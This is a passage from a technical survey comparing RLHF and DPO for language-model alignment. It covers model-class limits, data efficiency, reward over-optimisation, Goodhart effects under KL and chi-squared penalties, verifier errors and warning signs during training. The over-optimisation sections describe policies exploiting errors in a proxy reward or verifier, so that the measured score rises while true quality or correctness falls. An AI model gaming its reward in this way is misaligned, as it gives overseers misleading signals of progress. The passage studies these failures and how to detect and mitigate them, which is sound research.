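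| DPO, nearly all pairs A–C | 1.00 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally common | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A–B | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 2.42 |

The three DPO rows use the same human preferences and differ only in the number of comparisons per pair, which determines whether DPO improves the policy or harms it. Better coverage by the reference policy would not help, because it already gives each of the three answers a probability of one third. Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO under global coverage does not apply here, because it assumes an accurate implicit reward and no value of θ provides one.

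Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, derive an identity that explains the difference. A small step that improves the shared objective is also a step that reduces the squared error

[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) − (r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′))]²,

averaged over pairs of answers drawn from the current policy. Here r is the true reward and r̂ the policy's implicit reward. RLHF and DPO are therefore both trying to match reward gaps. RLHF gives most weight to pairs that the policy itself would produce, while DPO gives most weight to pairs that are common in the dataset, and uses a logistic loss in place of a squared one. If one policy matches every gap exactly, the weights make no difference. If none does, each method settles for a different compromise.

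### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, keeps DPO's fixed dataset but gives each answer in it a trainable offset, which the loss adds to the answer's implicit reward. The offsets can then absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. To stop them from absorbing anything else, AuxDPO requires that the offsets, each multiplied by the gradient of its answer's log-probability under the reference policy, average to zero over the reference policy's answers.

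In the example, a small increase in θ raises the log-probability of A, lowers that of B by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. The constraint therefore forces A and B to have the same offset but leaves C's free. The gap between A and B has to come from the policy alone, which requires 2βθ = −1. With β = 1, AuxDPO reaches θ = −0.5 regardless of how often each pair is compared, as long as all three pairs are included. This is in the right direction but short of the RLHF policy's θ = −1. The theory behind AuxDPO is an approximation for large β, and at β = 10 the two methods nearly agree, with θ = −0.050 for AuxDPO and θ = −0.053 for RLHF.

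Full fine-tuning of a language model adjusts far more parameters than the dataset has answers, so enforcing the exact constraint on those answers alone would usually force every offset to zero. The implementation for large models therefore penalises violations of the constraint within each batch and keeps the offsets from vanishing.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Training on UltraFeedback raised its score to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, the model scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO was also better than DPO at ranking preferred answers above rejected ones in every setting, although IPO beat AuxDPO in one.

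In further runs with part of the network frozen, AuxDPO's advantage was especially clear when only the last layer or a small adapter could change. This fits the theory, because a more restricted policy class is less likely to include π*. None of these experiments included RLHF, so they show that AuxDPO can improve on DPO but not that it ends closer to the RLHF policy.

### Which of the two models is too limited?

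Gopalan and colleagues' comparison assumes that RLHF has an accurate reward model. But a reward model is a neural network and can also be unable to represent the true reward. Shi and colleagues work through the possible combinations. They assume unlimited data and judge each method by the shared objective under the true reward.

One of their constructions, used in different ways, covers four cases. Answers A and B both have a reward of 1, C has a reward of 0, and the reference gives each a probability of one third. The restriction is that a model has to score C exactly halfway between A and B. For the reward model this applies to its scores, and for the policy to its log-ratios. With β = 0.1, the shared objective comes to:

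| Model with the restriction | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Policy only | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Reward model only | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A value of 0.67 means that the method has learned nothing, because the reference itself scores 0.67.

When only the policy has the restriction, C's implicit reward must lie halfway between those of A and B. Labellers choose A over B half the time, so the DPO loss pulls the implicit rewards of A and B together, and C ends up with the same value. RLHF's reward model learns that A and B are good and C is bad. Its policy then avoids C by giving up one of the two good answers and producing the other almost every time. DPO does not produce this policy because it predicts the preferences between A and B badly.

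When only the reward model has the restriction, the same conflict instead makes the reward model score all three answers equally, which leaves reinforcement learning no difference in reward to learn from. DPO has no separate reward model, so its unrestricted policy fits every preference.

The last row is an example of a general result. If the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that the policy can represent implicitly, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, even when neither model can represent the true reward. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, a reward model with the same single parameter would learn that A is best and C second, so RLHF would make the same mistake as DPO. Shi and colleagues also construct cases where one class of models is larger than the other but neither contains the true reward. DPO does better in some of these cases and RLHF in others.

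Collecting new comparisons during training does not always help. When the reward model and the policy are equally limited, DPO on newly sampled pairs can outperform both RLHF and ordinary DPO, because the new pairs shift the fit towards answers the policy now gives. But Shi and colleagues give an example where only the policy is limited and online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to imitate the RLHF objective.

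Experiments tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. The policy was limited by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when the policy was limited and the reward was exact. Online DPO did better when the reward model was limited, whether or not the policy was also limited.

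RLHF still had an advantage when neither model was limited, and the advantage grew as the experimenters multiplied the reward by larger constants. The theory predicts this for online DPO, because its logistic loss stops resembling the squared error above when reward gaps are large. Each experiment used three random seeds. In the runs with an exact reward, RLHF received the classifier itself as its reward model, so those runs leave out the difficulty of learning a reward from preferences.

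### Why a reward may be easier to learn than a policy

We need empirical evidence to tell which row of the table describes real training. Developers have often used reward models much smaller than their policies, such as a 6-billion-parameter reward model for the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT. This might mean that the reward model is usually the weak point, though Shi and colleagues argue that a smaller network can be enough for the reward because the policy has the harder job.

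A reward model scores only finished answers, but the best policy has to choose each token with an eye to everything that could follow. Its next-token probabilities are the reference's, multiplied by exp(q/β), where for any token before the last

q = β · log E[exp(r/β)].

The average is over the ways in which the reference might complete the answer after that token.

Suppose a finished answer has a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and β = 0.1. The reference reaches a correct answer 10% of the time after one opening token and 50% of the time after another. The values of q are 0.77 and 0.93, so the ratio of the second opening's probability to the first's is five times as large under the best policy as under the reference. To match this ratio, the policy has to encode how often the reference would succeed after each opening, while the reward model only has to score finished answers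 as correct or incorrect.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) offer a similar explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They try to explain why RLHF often does better than DPO even though its second stage adds no human judgements. The reward model learns from the same labels as DPO, and it can lose information from them but cannot add any. Their hypothesis, as Shi and colleagues summarise it, is that when the true reward is simpler than the policies that are optimal for it, fitting a reward first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Swamy and colleagues connect this with the gap between generation and verification, the observation that checking an answer can be easier than producing one.

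If this is right, the advantage should disappear when the reward model has to learn something as complicated as the policy does. Swamy and colleagues also proved, before Shi and colleagues did, that RLHF and DPO perform equally well when their model classes match. Shi and colleagues cite two of their experimental results as support. A policy needed a larger network than a reward model to avoid being the limiting factor, and with Pythia 1.4B, sampling new pairs online did little to improve DPO.

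### How much data each method needs

Even if both networks are large enough, a simpler target may take fewer comparisons to learn. Shi and colleagues prove a version of this for answers of two tokens. The model describes each token by d features, but the reward for the first token depends on only k of them. The best policy's choice of first token also has to allow for what comes next, which generally involves all d features. With n comparisons, the squared error in the learned reward gaps is, up to constants and minor factors:

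- at least d/n for DPO, whatever estimator it uses
- at most k · log d / n for a reward model that searches for the best set of k features

With d = 4,096 and k = 10, k · log d is 83, so the reward model's error could be about 50 times smaller for the same number of comparisons.

This advantage is proven only for a search through every set of k features, which is impractical when d is large. A practical method penalises the total size of the weights, and its proven upper limit on the error is √(k · log d / n). DPO's lower limit is proven only when n is at least about d², or 17 million comparisons in this example. At that size the practical method's upper limit is about nine times larger than DPO's lower limit, and it falls more slowly as n grows. The practical method may do better than its limit, but this has not been proven. Both methods also differ from the ordinary reward-model loss, which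 does nothing explicit to look for a small set of features.

The size of the gain also depends on how few features matter. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. With 4,096 features and those shares, DPO's error would be roughly 1.6 to 2.9 times the reward model's, ignoring constant factors. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, use the result as a reason to train a reward model first, but describe its strongest separations as stylised.

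One experiment gives some support to the weaker claim that a reward is easier to learn from limited data. Shi and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset, once as reward models and once with DPO. As the number of pairs fell, the separate reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, both for labels about which answer was better and for labels about which was safer. The comparison covers only the first stage of RLHF.

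## Over-optimisation despite the penalty

One reason to stay near the reference policy is to keep training where the estimated reward is reliable. Experiments with both RLHF and DPO have still found over-optimisation. As the policy moves away from the reference, the quality of its answers rises and then falls, while the quantity that training optimises keeps improving.

### Gold and proxy reward models

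Tracing such a curve with human labels would be very expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model in place of the labellers. This "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, defined the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then trained a policy on a proxy's scores and recorded the policy's gold score during training.

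The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the reverse KL from the starting policy, they found that the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d).

Gao and colleagues write a and b as α and β, but their β is not the KL coefficient. The size of the proxy hardly affected a, while b shrank as the proxy grew. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a is 1 and b is 0.4, for example, the gain peaks at 1.8 when the KL is 20 nats, drops to 0.8 at 100 nats and turns negative above 148 nats. If b is 0.3 and a is still 1, the gain peaks at 3.1 when the KL is 106 nats.

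Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to a KL of 5.9 nats. Reinforcement learning reached the same gold score at a much higher KL, so they warn against using KL to compare how strongly different methods have optimised. The warning presumably also applies to comparing RLHF with DPO, so an RLHF policy and a DPO policy that are both at 20 nats could be over-optimised to different degrees.

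Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When the experimenters added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved, but it levelled off sooner, much as if the run had been stopped early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given KL without raising the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings, and they tested the penalty with only one size of policy and reward model. If it holds more widely, choosing β amounts to choosing where on the curve to stop. That would fit the InstructGPT results, in which human raters disliked both the unpenalised model and the heavily penalised one.

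New labels could change the curve. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and fits a new reward model to fresh labels before each stage. If a and b stay constant and the stage distances add up to d, the formula predicts an extra gain of b · d · log k. At the first peak above, four stages would raise the gain from 1.8 to 4.3. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

### How much KL the labels can support

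Gao and colleagues found that more labels led to higher gold scores, but no simple rule for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each answer has an independent true reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the reference policy chooses between answers without regard to reward. A policy that learns from M comparisons and has a KL of at most K can then raise the average reward by no more than

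σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, σ√(2K), accounts for the square root of the KL in Gao and colleagues' formula. The second reflects how little the labels reveal about which answers are best. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, it stops the gain from growing once the KL passes 6.4 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would add only 2.3 nats.

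In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. The tests used best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting of the reference policy's answers. Reinforcement learning needs more KL for the same gain, so the number of nats does not apply to RLHF, although the slow growth with M might.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

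DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries. SLiC is a related loss that stops widening the implicit-reward gap once it reaches 1. They tried seven values of β and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

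With all three losses, win rates rose with the KL up to a point and then fell. The runs with the smallest β, and so the weakest penalty, performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the KL continued to grow. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted much farther from the reference than the larger models and over-optimised almost immediately. IPO generally ended closer to the reference, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimisation, which fits its finite target for each pair.

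Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates. A quadratic curve in √KL fitted about as well, so the fit is weak evidence that RLHF and DPO fail for the same reason. In RLHF, the policy finds errors in a fixed reward model by sampling, whereas DPO can make unlabelled answers more likely with no comparison to correct the change.

A toy experiment isolated this effect by training a small network to choose paths through a tree, using three demonstrations and a single preference between two paths. Training with DPO, IPO and SLiC, at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, moved substantial probability to paths outside the training data. Results varied between repeated DPO runs, as expected when many policies fit the same preference.

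In the language-model runs, Rafailov and colleagues had fine-tuned the reference on the preferred summaries, so the average fall in those summaries' log-probability roughly measures the forward KL. As this likelihood displacement grew, win rates first improved and then dropped.

### Importance-sampled DPO

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace the problem to the source of the pairs. When Δ, the log-ratio gap between the preferred and rejected answers, is small, the DPO loss on a pair is approximately

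0.69 − βΔ/2 + β²Δ²/8.

The second term rewards a wider gap, and the third limits it. If both answers came from the current policy, the average gradient of the third term would be proportional to the gradient of the reverse KL. With answers from the reference policy, this holds only while the current policy is still close to the reference.

Their method, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by

w = (π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) · (π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)),

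so that a pair counts in proportion to how often the current policy would produce it. For long answers these ratios can be enormous, so IS-DPO caps the weight. (The printed formula has a maximum where the description requires a minimum.) In their tests, a cap of about 2.7 worked best.

With such a low cap, the method can barely emphasise pairs that have become more likely. It mainly reduces the weight of pairs that have become much less likely under the policy. If each answer in a pair has lost 3 nats of log-probability, the pair's weight is 0.0025, so it hardly affects training. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to early stopping. The weights cannot penalise an answer that never appears in the data, but they stop the loss from pushing further on pairs that have already lost most of their probability.

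Tests of IS-DPO used Llama-3.2-3B, trained on summaries for two passes, with a gold reward model as both labeller and judge. With β = 0.01, DPO and most of the alternatives peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. IS-DPO kept improving or stayed level, and its KL from the reference settled near 30 nats (√KL ≈ 5.5). With β = 0.1, IS-DPO moved farther from the reference than the other methods and still had the best average win rate, so it does more than strengthen the penalty. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's answers to the dataset's preferred ones 74.0% of the time, against 71.1% for DPO's. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rates were 6.3% for IS-DPO and 5.8% for DPO. IS-DPO calculates its weights from log-probabilities that DPO already computes, so it adds very little computation.

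### What a small KL can hide

KL divergence is an average, so a large change in the probability of a rare answer may barely affect it. Suppose the reference policy gives an answer once in a million samples and training raises this to once in a hundred. The answer is now 10,000 times as likely, but the reverse KL is only 0.08 nats. With β = 0.1, the penalty lowers the objective by 0.008, and a reward 1 point above average for that answer is enough to offset the penalty. Gao and colleagues likewise note that a small, well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially while the KL stays small.

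*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, with a probability of 1/t³ of exceeding t. The table shows what happens when a policy raises the total probability of answers with rewards above t to 1/t, without changing the relative probabilities within the groups above and below t. The last column gives the limit σ√(2K) for normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1.

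| Reward threshold t | Probability under the reference | Probability under the policy | Reverse KL | Gain in average proxy reward | Largest gain with normal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 1.5 | 0.007 |

When the reward is heavy-tailed, the policy can get the same gain for almost no KL by choosing rarer and more extreme answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any such reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. If the extreme scores are errors and true quality is light-tailed, such a policy is no better than the reference. They name this failure after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

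Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are independent of true quality. When the reward is the sum of quality and an independent error, the best policy's factor exp(reward/β) is the product of a quality factor and an error factor, so lowering β raises quality as well as error. Kwa and colleagues conclude that quality can then grow without limit, provided it has no upper bound.

Researchers looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. Scores for random tokens were also consistent with light tails, though less clearly for Starling. An automated search for high-scoring text found a sequence that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. The chat model was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of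 KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about the two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible text.

Light tails leave Gao and colleagues' falling gold scores unexplained. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on quality. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exact except for answers with quality between −1 and 1, whose scores have added noise with a standard deviation of 2. The very highest scores then go almost entirely to these mediocre answers. However hard the policy optimises the score, average quality levels off at 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0.)

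The heavy-tailed theorem shows that bad policies with low KL divergence exist, but not that training finds them. Clipping the reward scores rules out the unbounded form of the problem, but it can introduce error when real outcomes are heavy-tailed, as with a trading agent's profits and losses.

### Replacing KL with a chi-squared penalty

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes the chi-squared divergence, which up to constants is the average of π/π_ref over the policy's answers. This penalty grows with the probability ratio itself rather than its logarithm, so it is much larger when the policy strongly favours an answer that is rare under the reference. An answer with probability one in a million under the reference and 1% under the policy adds about 0.09 to the KL but 100 to this average.

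They choose this divergence because it limits how far reward errors can grow when the policy changes. If e(y) is the error for answer y, then

E_π[|e|] ≤ √( E_π[π/π_ref] · E_ref[e²] ).

Labels on the reference policy's answers keep the last factor small. The other factor determines how much of the accuracy on those answers carries over to the new policy.

χPO changes one line of DPO. It replaces log z in the implicit reward with z + log z, where z = π/π_ref. The logarithm stays because, under a pure chi-squared penalty, the best policy can give an answer a probability of exactly zero, which makes it impossible to recover the reward from the policy. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best χPO policy raises an answer's probability by a factor of at most 1 + R/β, compared with up to exp(R/β) under a KL penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

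One of Huang and colleagues' examples has four answers. With one choice of numbers, the reference gives a safe answer (reward 0.5) half the time and a poor one (reward 0) 49% of the time. The best answer (reward 1) and a bad one (reward 0) each have a probability of 0.5%. If neither rare answer appears in the data, the labels cannot show which is better, and the fitted reward may swap them. The exact optima for this mistaken reward are:

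| Policy | Safe answer | Overrated bad answer | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.22 (its best value here) | 83% | 8% | 0.42 |
| KL and chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

DPO and RLHF both over-optimise despite the KL penalty if they learn the same reward. Huang and colleagues also describe an RLHF version of their own penalty.

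Their main theorem bounds how far χPO's true reward can fall short of that of any policy the developer might have wanted. With n comparisons and a well-chosen β, the shortfall is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is the average ratio π/π_ref for that desired policy. DPO's guarantees depend instead on global coverage. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, pairs sampled from the reference, and a network that can represent the best χPO policy. The best β also depends on C, which the developer does not know. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have such a guarantee for preferences that do not follow a reward.

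The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption that implicit rewards are bounded for every possible answer. In the earlier example with an unlabelled third answer, the policy (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) has the same χPO loss as the reference, just as it has the same DPO loss. The loss therefore does not exclude this policy, although the assumption does. χPO clips the implicit-reward gaps of labelled pairs, but this does not limit the third answer.

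Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summaries with Pythia 1B. GPT-4o judged the win rates, averaged over three seeds:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO was far more robust to a low β and to long training. Part of this is unsurprising, because at the same β it has an extra penalty and stays closer to the reference. At the best setting for each method, the difference was within the noise. Nguyen and colleagues also found that χPO resisted over-optimisation on summaries at low β, but on dialogue GPT-4 gave it a win rate of 67.2%, below DPO's 71.1%.

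### When the reward cannot tell two answers apart

Even a stricter penalty measures how far the policy moves, not whether it improves. Suppose the reference policy gives a correct answer and a wrong answer 10% probability each, and an automatic checker accepts both. One policy raises the correct answer to 50% and leaves the wrong one at 10%, while another does the reverse. Both have an average reward of 0.6, a KL of 0.53 nats and the same chi-squared divergence. The objective therefore scores them equally, although the first is correct five times as often.

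In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse this problem in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where such a checker, or verifier, supplies the reward. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If it accepts 50% of answers at first and 20% of those are wrong, 40% of all answers are correct. If it later accepts 60% but 40% of those are wrong, only 36% of all answers are correct, although the reward curve shows a clear improvement.

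Moya and colleagues prove that no correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer wrong answers that the verifier accepts without also losing correct ones. Swapping the roles of a correct answer and an accepted error would leave every prompt, sample and reward in the record unchanged, so a correction that helps in one case does harm in the other. They note that regularisation has the same limit, since it uses no further information about correctness. The argument extends to DPO if the same verifier labels the pairs. They propose checking the true correctness of some accepted answers and using the results to adjust the policy's updates. In a language-model experiment where verifier reward rose while correctness fell, this adjustment reversed the decline.

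### Warning signs during training

A developer who cannot prevent over-optimisation can still try to notice it. The two methods make different information available:

| Sign | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | The code estimates it on every batch | The developer must sample answers from saved checkpoints |
| Reward curve | Reward-model scores for the policy's own answers | Implicit rewards for the dataset's answers |
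| Log-probability of preferred answers | Requires a separate calculation | Already computed in training |
| Fresh answers to judge | Training generates them | The developer must generate them |

In Gao and colleagues' RLHF runs, the proxy score and the KL rose both before and after the gold score peaked, so neither curve showed where the peak was. DPO's curves are even less informative. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between win rate and how accurately the implicit reward ranked the pairs, and the training loss was no better a guide. The log-probability of preferred answers does show drift, but it starts falling while quality is still improving.

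DPO users can get the missing measurements with fairly little computation. Rafailov and colleagues evaluated each checkpoint on 256 prompts. Ten such checks require 2,560 new answers, while one pass over their training data processes 184,000 existing ones. Generating text is slower than processing it, but these checks need far less sampling than HyPO, which samples at every step for its KL penalty. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the reverse KL using a version of K3 with one new answer per prompt, but the ratio in their printed formula is inverted, which would greatly overstate a large KL.

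Small checks can miss rare failures. A sample of 256 answers has a 92% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers, but only a 23% chance if it occurs in 0.1%. An RLHF run that samples 100,000 answers would include about 100 examples of the rarer behaviour, though a person or an automated check would still have to recognise them as bad.

To recognise bad answers, both methods need a judge that does not share the reward model's errors. A win rate from 256 comparisons has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to locate the peak precisely. Ten such checks need 2,560 judgements, equal to about 3% of the labels in the summarisation dataset.

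## Head-to-head results and current training recipes

Most comparisons of RLHF with DPO change three things at once. RLHF uses a different loss, trains on fresh samples from the current policy, and scores those samples with a separate reward model. Experiments with online versions of DPO, which let researchers change these one at a time, suggest that much of RLHF's advantage comes from the fresh samples. Few studies compare policies at the same final KL divergence from the reference, so a policy with a higher score may simply have moved farther from it.

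### The original DPO experiments

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on three tasks. On the first, writing positive film reviews, both methods started from the same fine-tuned GPT-2 Large model and learned from pairs labelled by a sentiment classifier. The 22 runs covered several methods, including DPO at four values of β and PPO at four target KLs. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured the average true reward and the reverse KL from the reference policy. DPO had the highest reward at every KL.

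DPO even beat PPO runs that received the classifier's score directly as their reward. No method can beat the exact optimum of the shared objective at a given KL, so these PPO runs must not have reached it. This is good evidence that DPO was easier to optimise on this task, but not that RLHF itself is limited.

For summarisation, DPO and PPO both started from the same GPT-J model. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned DPO's β, and the comparison did not control for the final KL. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

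The dialogue experiment had no useful PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO model but found no prompt or sampling temperature that made it beat the base version of Pythia 2.8B. They instead compared DPO with the best of 128 sampled answers, chosen by a reward model, and DPO did about as well or better. The public model had a different starting point and unknown tuning, so its failure is weak evidence against PPO.

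### PPO with better settings

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that DPO has a basic weakness and that poor settings had limited PPO's performance. Their counterexample has three answers, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The preference data contain one comparison, in which the first answer is preferred to the second. Any policy that never gives the second answer minimises the DPO loss, including (0.1, 0, 0.9), which gives the third answer 90% of the time although the reference policy never gives it. RLHF excludes that policy because its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite.

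The counterexample includes a comparison in which one answer is always preferred, and another answer that does not appear in the data. Under either method, fitting that preference exactly requires an infinite reward gap, so real training would only approach these solutions. Xu and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which the reference policy gave every answer a nonzero probability. DPO raised the probability of one unlabelled answer from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO's KL penalty limited such increases.

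They then improved PPO in three steps. Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a common mean and spread. Larger batches make the gradient less noisy. The reference policy follows a moving average of the trained policy, much as in TR-DPO's soft updates. The dialogue column below gives scores from a reward model not used in training, and the coding columns give the share of problems that at least one of five programs solved.

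| Training | Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | Introductory coding, Code Llama 34B | Competition coding, Code Llama 34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO, batch size 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

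The settings made little difference on dialogue, but on coding, PPO improved the model with some settings and made it worse with others. A comparison using basic PPO would have badly underrated the method.

On dialogue, PPO and DPO started from the same model and used the same labelled data and β = 0.1. PPO scored 0.718 and DPO 0.611. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's to 30, with 28 ties. By a sign test, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. Human raters also favoured PPO, by 45% to 29%. Xu and colleagues tuned DPO's batch size but gave PPO more passes over the data. They did not report the final KL.

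Iterative DPO samples new answers from the latest policy, labels them with a reward model, and trains again with that policy as the reference. In the same study, it raised the dialogue score to 0.678, closing about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO.

In a safety experiment, the starting model had been trained on general instructions that differed from the preference data. DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5%. When the starting model was first fine-tuned on safe answers from the dataset, DPO's rate rose to 71.8%. Iterative DPO reached 99.9% by its third round, but its answers were much less helpful than PPO's. DPO's results thus depended heavily on whether the starting policy resembled the data. They also depended on the starting model in coding, where DPO solved 0.24% of problems from a 13-billion-parameter base model and 12.8% from a fine-tuned one. PPO solved 13.8% and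 15.1% from the same two models.

The largest gap was on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems. The fine-tuned 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of them when it could sample 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2% and ordinary DPO to zero. But PPO training could test every new program the model wrote, whereas ordinary DPO used a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs. PPO therefore had far more information about correctness, so the gap can't be attributed to the loss function alone.

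PPO did not always help either. On introductory problems, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 29.4% after PPO and 30.0% before it.

### Preference data matters more than the choice of method

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* made a broader comparison in 2024. Both methods started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and used the same labels from each of five datasets. The researchers tuned both in pilot runs and settled on β = 0.01 for DPO and 0.05 for PPO, but did not match the final KL.

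PPO's average score across 11 benchmarks was 0.7 points higher than DPO's. PPO led by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, and trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. The safety lead came almost entirely from one dataset of chatbot conversations, on which PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores differed by less than a point.

The choice of data had a much larger effect. With DPO, average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets, compared with 56.8 before preference training. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, whose labels averaged separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. The worst dataset came from public votes on chatbot answers, and training on it greatly reduced safety.

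A better reward model helped PPO less than expected. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average score only from 62.2 to 62.8, although accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 53% to 58%. When the training prompts also came from GSM8K, accuracy reached 62%. Unlike ordinary DPO, PPO can train on such prompts without labelled answers. However, training a Llama 3 model with PPO on a similar mixture of extra prompts lowered its score from 61.3 to 58.9.

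In this study, PPO led DPO by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets, and the lead was no larger on any of the others. These scores do not support the reading in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), which cites the study as showing that DPO can match PPO when the preference data is good.

Later studies agree that data matters but differ on which aspects matter most. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) kept DPO training fixed and found that a carefully selected mixture beat larger individual datasets. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* concluded that the quality of the preferred answers matters most. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, however, training on answer pairs written by strong, middling and weak models gave average scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. Accurate labels seemed to matter more in that study than which models wrote the answers.

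### Online and offline training at equal KL

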